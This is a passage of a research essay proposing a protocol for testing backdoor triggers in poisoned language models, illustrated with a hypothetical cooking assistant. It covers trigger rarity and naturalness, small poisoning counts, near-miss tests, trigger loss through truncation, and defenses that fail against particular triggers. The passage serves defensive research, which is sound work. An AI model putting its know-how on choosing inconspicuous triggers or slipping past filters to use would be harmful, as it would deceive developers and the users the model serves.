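The survey also suggests that experiments often use too much poison. Grosse and colleagues compared 32 backdoor papers with their survey results, and 20 of the papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. The researchers estimate that fewer than 10.7% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. That much poison can also hide how much the choice of trigger matters.

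He et al. argue that studies of language-model backdoors rarely justify the access to training data they assume an attacker has. Developers clean the text they collect from the web and supervise the writing of instruction and preference data. Even if poisoned data gets through, later training may weaken its effect, so a backdoor planted during instruction tuning could disappear during preference tuning. He et al. acknowledge that an attacker could still gain access by editing public web pages or taking a job labelling preference data. Their doubts are reasonable, but the paper predates the finding by Souly et al. that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, which makes limited access more dangerous than one would expect from the percentage of data poisoned.

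Neither the survey nor the position paper contains evidence about which triggers attackers use. Grosse and colleagues asked about access, and note that nobody knows what quality checks companies apply to public data. If those checks remove nonsense strings but keep celebrities' names, an outsider would have to use ordinary words, while an insider who adds examples after the checks could also use nonsense strings. The survey is from 2023, covered AI in general, and left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so its percentages may not describe the companies that train today's chat models.

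## What would a realistic trigger test require?

Few experiments change only the trigger, and even fewer test it in forms that ordinary users would type. A test that does both needs a planned set of triggers, a clean model, several kinds of test question and a check that the trigger reaches the model. Researchers have tried most of these measures, but in separate studies.

### Choosing the triggers

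The triggers should differ in rarity, conspicuousness and freedom of wording (whether they can be phrased in different ways). Two levels of each property give eight combinations, which could look like this for the cooking assistant.

| | Fixed wording | Free wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, conspicuous | "cf" in the middle of a sentence | a question in rhyme |
| Rare, inconspicuous | "Fannie Farmer", a cookbook author whom the clean data never mentions | cooking at high altitude |
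| Common, conspicuous | "butter" where a verb should stand | a stray remark about soup in a question about cake |
| Common, inconspicuous | "olive oil" where it fits | the topic of soup |

A researcher who can't test eight triggers could use four: "cf", "Fannie Farmer", "olive oil" and the topic of soup. Moving from "cf" to "Fannie Farmer" changes only conspicuousness, from there to "olive oil" only rarity, and from there to soup only how freely the trigger can be worded. But with four triggers the researcher can't tell, for example, whether rarity matters more for a topic than for a name.

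Phrases also differ in length and meaning, which could affect the result. A cleaner way to vary rarity is to keep one phrase, such as "Julia Child", and change how many clean questions mention it, say 0, 10, 100 or 1,000. The name looks equally natural each time. De Muri and colleagues did something similar with distillation prompts, gradually restoring the instructions that contained trigger words.

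### Counting the trigger in clean data

Researchers should count how often a trigger occurs in the clean data, because impressions of rarity are unreliable. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a defense on three everyday words. (This is not the group behind the statistical theory.) "Given" occurred in 23% of the clean instructions and "function" in 15%, but "please" occurred in only 0.1%, so it was rare in that dataset despite being an everyday word.

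A realistic test requires counting how often the trigger appears in the tuning data, because that affects what the model learns, and in a large collection of real conversations, because that indicates how often users will type it. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) counts candidate words in three chat datasets, including WildChat, which contains about a million real conversations with chatbots. The chosen word, "dormant", was infrequent in all three.

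Users may still type a trigger that never appears in a sample of their questions. If it appears in none of n randomly chosen questions, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For an assistant that answers 10 million questions a day, finding no triggers in a sample of 10,000 is therefore compatible with up to about 3,000 uses a day.

A topic can't be identified by a fixed string, so someone has to label a random sample of questions to estimate how often it comes up. If 30 of 500 sampled questions are about soup, the estimate is 6%, plus or minus about two percentage points.

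### Holding everything else constant

Each trigger needs to be tested with the same model, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples. Testing several small numbers, such as 25, 50 and 100, is better than testing one large number, which can hide differences between triggers.

The poisoned examples also have to be spread through training in the same way for each trigger. In their language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the set of examples processed before each weight update. Backdoors planted with different mixtures of poisoned and clean data all worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different speeds during later clean training. If one trigger's examples were shuffled and another's came in blocks, a difference caused by the ordering could be mistaken for an effect of the trigger.

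The target answers should also come from a single source, unlike those in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. With fixed triggers, the researcher can reuse the same 100 questions and answers and change only the trigger. That isn't possible when the trigger is soup, because the questions have to be about it. The closest alternative is to have the same model write all the target answers from the same instructions.

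Two studies that compared triggers at the same poisoning rate suggest that odd triggers don't always succeed most often. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker hides triggers in a public set of exam questions that developers may train on. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the topic of AI worked as a trigger 99.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% for invisible zero-width characters. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) compared four triggers in BERT classifiers at rates of 1% to 20%. The fixed sentence "I watch this 3D movie" usually did better than odd words.

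### Training a clean control

Measuring net attack success requires a clean model, and one can serve the whole panel if it answers the test questions for every trigger. Each trigger still needs its own baseline, because the rate at which a clean model gives the attacker's label can differ between triggers. When Cui and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned film reviews and trained BERT on the rest, the model still gave the attacker's label to 12% of reviews with odd words and 32% of those with a rewritten sentence structure.

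A topic trigger needs an additional control. The 100 poisoned soup questions also give the model extra training on soup, which might change its answers even without the attacker's behaviour. A second clean model, trained on the same 100 questions with normal answers, would show how much of the change comes from that extra training.

A realistic test should repeat every run with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data. Otherwise, a gap of a few points between the triggers "cf" and "Julia Child" could be due to chance. Souly and colleagues used three seeds for each pretraining setting and reported the median of five runs for each fine-tuning setting.

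### Measuring naturalness

Cui and colleagues also released OpenBackdoor, a toolkit with 12 attacks and five defenses, and proposed three automatic measures of how natural a triggered text is. Two compare the text before and after the attacker adds the trigger:

change in perplexity = perplexity with trigger − perplexity without trigger

change in grammar errors = errors with trigger − errors without trigger

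For the third, a program called Universal Sentence Encoder turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between the lists for the original text and the version with the trigger measures how much of the meaning the trigger preserves, with identical texts scoring 100. The table gives the average scores for single sentences from film reviews.

| Trigger | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Preserved meaning |
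|---|---|---|---|
| Odd word | +413 | +0.74 | 93.0 |
| "I watch this 3D movie" | −142 | +0.04 | 83.8 |
| Sentence structure | −167 | +0.71 | 66.5 |
| Biblical style | +228 | −2.61 | 59.4 |

A different trigger does best on each measure. The rewritten sentence structure lowers perplexity most, the biblical style removes the most grammar errors, and the odd word preserves meaning best. The ranking also changes with the type of text. In news stories, the odd word looked more natural because it raised perplexity by only 18, while the rewritten sentence structure raised it by 635.

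All three measures can miss an awkward insertion that a reader would notice at once. In one of the printed examples, "I watch this 3D movie" interrupts a review between "a" and "future". Yet on average this trigger lowered perplexity and added almost no grammar errors. Its words are easy to predict from one another, which lowers the perplexity of the whole text.

A realistic test therefore also needs human judgement. Readers who do not know the trigger could look through a mixture of original and triggered questions and mark any that seem strange. They should judge the poisoned training examples and the triggered test questions separately, because an attacker may hide the trigger in one and not the other, as Xue and colleagues did.

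### Traces inside the model

A trigger that looks natural can still leave clear traces inside the model. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) studied this in image classifiers. They measured how much the trigger changed the picture (input space), how far the model's internal representations of triggered and clean pictures differed (feature space), and how strongly the backdoor was concentrated in particular parts of the network (parameter space).

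The main comparison covered ten attacks on one network design, with four datasets and various poisoning rates, for a total of 76 combinations. Tajalli and colleagues ranked these combinations by each measure and calculated how well the rankings agreed, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
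|---|---|
| Two measures of the picture | +0.66 |
| Picture and internal representations | −0.11 |
| Picture and network parts | −0.24 |
| Internal representations and network parts | +0.35 |

A trigger that hardly changes the picture is therefore no more likely to be hard to find inside the network. No attack left the smallest trace in all three spaces. For instance, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours was the least visible in the picture, but others left smaller traces inside the model.

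A small trace can also mean that the attack failed. At a poisoning rate of 5%, one attack designed to hide its internal representations succeeded on only 30% of triggered pictures in a standard dataset. Tajalli and colleagues excluded the 15 combinations with success rates below 60% and still found no attack that left the smallest trace everywhere. They recommend always reporting attack success alongside these measurements.

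The exact correlations probably don't carry over to text. Tajalli and colleagues designed their parameter measures for networks that process images in channels, and language models would need other measures, perhaps based on attention heads. But the same distinction applies, so a test of whether a text trigger is hard to detect should examine the model's representations and weights as well as the words.

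### Testing more than the exact trigger

A model should face several sets of questions after training. The table gives examples for two of the triggers.

| Test questions | "Julia Child" | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Trained form | new questions with her full name | none, since the wording is free |
| Unseen rewordings | "Mrs Child" | questions about broth that never mention soup |
| Near misses | another television cook | gravy or stew |
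| Natural uses | real questions that mention her | real questions about soup |
| No trigger | the same questions without her name | similar questions about salad |

A realistic test needs both rewordings, which show whether a backdoor reacts to a meaning or only to a string, and near misses, which show what else activates it. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), the trigger was the word "DISRUPT" in square brackets, combined with a particular physical state, and the backdoor made a robot fail at sorting cubes. It worked 67% of the time with the exact word and 69% with a lowercase, spaced variant, but never with ordinary wording such as "attack now". Two unrelated words in brackets, "KEY" and "STOP", also activated it 48% and 32% of the time, so the brackets evidently mattered. Someone who tested only ordinary rewordings would have missed this and might have concluded that the backdoor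 was precise.

A realistic test should include several kinds of near miss, such as partial and reordered triggers. *BadEngram* (2026), which attacks a memory component of language models, reports a success rate of 96.6% for the exact sequence of tokens. The first five tokens alone worked 79.8% of the time, while reversing or scrambling the whole sequence worked about 0.1% of the time. The backdoor would have looked almost perfectly selective in a test that used only scrambled tokens, and barely selective in one that used only the first five.

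To test natural uses of a trigger, the researcher should take questions that already contain it from real conversations rather than insert it. People mention Julia Child at different points in a question and for different reasons, while an insertion program may always put her name at the start. In the robot experiment, moving the trigger to the beginning of the instruction reduced its success rate to 20%. If the researcher finds no natural uses, as may happen with "cf", they should report that too.

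Testing a model without the trigger is more informative when each clean question is paired with a similar one that contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues created each clean input by deleting the trigger from a triggered input, so that the two had the same subject and phrasing. This works for "cf" and usually for a name. When the trigger is a topic, such as soup, deleting it changes what the question is about, so the researcher has to write a similar question about another dish.

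### Making sure the trigger reaches the model

Between the user's keyboard and the model, software adds a chat template (markers that separate the user's messages from the model's), and it may cut or summarise a long conversation. If this removes the trigger, the model behaves normally because it never saw the trigger, and the researcher may think that the backdoor is weak or that a defense worked. The measured success rate is

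measured ASR = d·a + (1 − d)·b

where d is the share of test inputs in which the trigger reaches the model, a is the success rate on those inputs, and b is the rate of the target behaviour on the rest. If a is 94% and b is 0.5%, but only 21% of triggers arrive, the measured rate is about 20%.

The 21% comes from a 2026 experiment that ran 916,200 trials without generating any model responses. Half of the trials contained a harmless marker standing in for a trigger, and the other half were identical except that they had no marker. The experimenter passed synthetic conversations, real conversations and long documents through the templates and tokenizers of four small models. The trials varied the marker's type and position, the input length limit (512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens) and how the software shortened inputs. The resulting tokens showed whether the marker had survived.

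| How the software shortens the input | Position of the marker | Markers that reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the beginning | start | 21% |
| Cuts the beginning | end | 94% |
| Keeps only recent messages | start | 33% |
| Keeps only recent messages | middle | 55% |
| Cuts the end | system prompt | 97% |

When the input was not shortened, practically all markers arrived, except some in tool output. Cutting the end of the input almost always removed markers in tool output, which matters for tests of agents that read web pages or files. None of the 458,100 inputs without a marker produced a false detection.

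These percentages depend on the input lengths and token limits, so they are not general estimates of how often triggers are cut off. Current models accept far more than 2,048 tokens, so a single cooking question would fit in any of them, but long conversations and agent tasks can still exceed a model's limit. A researcher should therefore save the tokens the model receives, count how many triggers remain, and report attack success both for all inputs and for those that kept the trigger.

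Summaries are harder to check. If software replaces an old message about onion soup with "the user asked about a broth", a search for the original words finds nothing, but a semantic trigger may still be present. The same experiment used an automatic score to detect surviving meaning, with 88% precision and 88% recall on a small set of hand-labelled examples. A topic that runs through a whole conversation should be less likely to disappear than a password that occurs once.

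The training data can go through a similar process, because developers sometimes have a language model rewrite examples. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports that the AI topic survived such rewriting in at least 99.5% of cases. The trigger "cf" would probably survive less often, since a question means the same without it.

### Reporting each defense trigger by trigger

A defense's average result across triggers can hide a complete failure against one of them. Cui and colleagues applied ONION and their own defense, CUBE, to poisoned training data, including a set of tweets labelled for hate speech. CUBE groups the texts by the model's internal representations and discards the small groups, on the assumption that they contain the poison. The table shows attack success after training on the filtered tweets.

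| Trigger | No defense | ONION | CUBE | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd word | 99.8% | 43.4% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 100% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 97.1% | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| Biblical style | 70.4% | 66.9% | 5.9% | 3.8% |

CUBE nearly eliminated three of the attacks but had no effect on the odd word, which one would expect to be the easiest trigger to catch. Its average attack success rate of about 30% therefore wrongly suggests that it weakened every attack. Odd words can make a good defense look useless, which is the opposite of the problem with ONION. On film reviews, however, CUBE did work against odd words, reducing their success rate from 100% to 16%.

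Newer defenses for language models vary in the same way. The defense in *BadLLM-TG* (2026) leaves attack success at 7.8% when the trigger is a fixed sentence, 11.3% for a style, 18.5% for inserted words and 29.1% for a sentence structure, an average of 16.7%. The defense by Wang and colleagues flags inputs that contain a trigger, with a threshold that also flags 5% of clean inputs. It caught 95% of triggered inputs on average when the trigger was a phrase of two or three words. But it caught only 61% when the phrase "beautiful butterfly gone" triggered a backdoor that inserts the attacker's content. It caught 100% when the same phrase triggered a backdoor that inserts malicious code, so a full report also needs to separate results by target behaviour.

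### A completed report

Suppose the prankster now wants the cooking assistant to recommend stock cubes. A researcher trains one model for each of three triggers, using 10,000 clean questions and 100 poisoned ones each time, and tests each model on 200 questions per set. The researcher then tries two defenses. One is a filter that deletes improbable words, and the other is fine-tuning on trusted cooking questions. All the numbers are invented. Each pair gives the percentage of answers that recommend stock cubes, first for the poisoned model and then for a clean one.

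| Trigger | Clean questions with the trigger | Main test | Rewordings | Near misses | Real questions | Main test after filter | Main test after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 0 | 96 / 1 | – | 3 / 1 | none found | 6 / 1 | 88 / 1 |
| "Julia Child" | 20 | 82 / 1 | 25 / 1 | 5 / 1 | 59 / 1 | 80 / 1 | 20 / 1 |
| Soup | 300 | 38 / 14 | 38 / 14 | 24 / 11 | 37 / 14 | 38 / 14 | 18 / 14 |

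(The main test for soup already uses new wording, so the two columns are the same.)

A developer who saw only the "cf" row would conclude that the attack almost always works, that the filter stops it, and that clean fine-tuning is nearly useless. They would install the filter and save the cost of retraining.

The advice about defenses is the opposite for the other two rows. The filter does almost nothing against "Julia Child" or soup, while fine-tuning greatly weakens both. After fine-tuning, the soup model recommends stock cubes only four percentage points more often than the clean model, a difference too small to detect reliably with 200 questions. An average would have hidden how unevenly the filter works, because it reduces the mean success rate from 72% to 41%, which looks like moderate protection against every trigger.

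The table also changes the estimate of how many people the attack would affect. If real users mention the triggers as often as the clean data does, about 2,000 in a million questions would mention Julia Child and 30,000 would be about soup. After subtracting the clean model's rate on real questions, the net success rate is 58% for Julia Child and 23% for soup, which gives roughly 1,200 and 6,900 extra recommendations. The soup backdoor has the lowest success rate but affects the most people, while "cf" affects practically nobody unless an attacker types it.

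The first row is still the relevant one for an attacker who types the trigger. A developer worried about both kinds of attacker may want both defenses, but would have to test them together, because the table gives results for each one alone.

### What the protocol costs

The full panel of eight triggers, three numbers of poisoned examples and three random seeds requires 72 poisoned models, the same number that Souly and colleagues pretrained. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, but every defense that retrains the model adds a training run for each poisoned model. The shorter panel, with four triggers, two numbers of poisoned examples and three seeds, requires 24 poisoned models. That seems a reasonable minimum for a study whose main claim is about triggers. A study of something else could use one odd token and one ordinary phrase, and limit its claims accordingly.

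Judgements of naturalness and meaning are partly subjective. People may disagree about whether gravy counts as soup or whether "Fannie Farmer" sounds strange in a question about cake. At least two people should label the test questions independently, and the paper should report how often they agreed. Publishing the questions lets others apply a stricter or looser definition.

New triggers make results harder to compare with older papers. Keeping "cf" as one row of the table allows some comparison, preferably with an additional run at the older papers' poisoning rate. The loss of comparability may be smaller than it seems, because *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* reports that results are sensitive to the test setup.

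Developers could tune their defenses to a standard panel, and Tajalli and colleagues give the same warning about their own measurements. One solution is to standardize the triggers' properties and the test procedure but change the triggers themselves. For example, testers could replace "Fannie Farmer" with another cookbook author before anyone builds a filter for her name.
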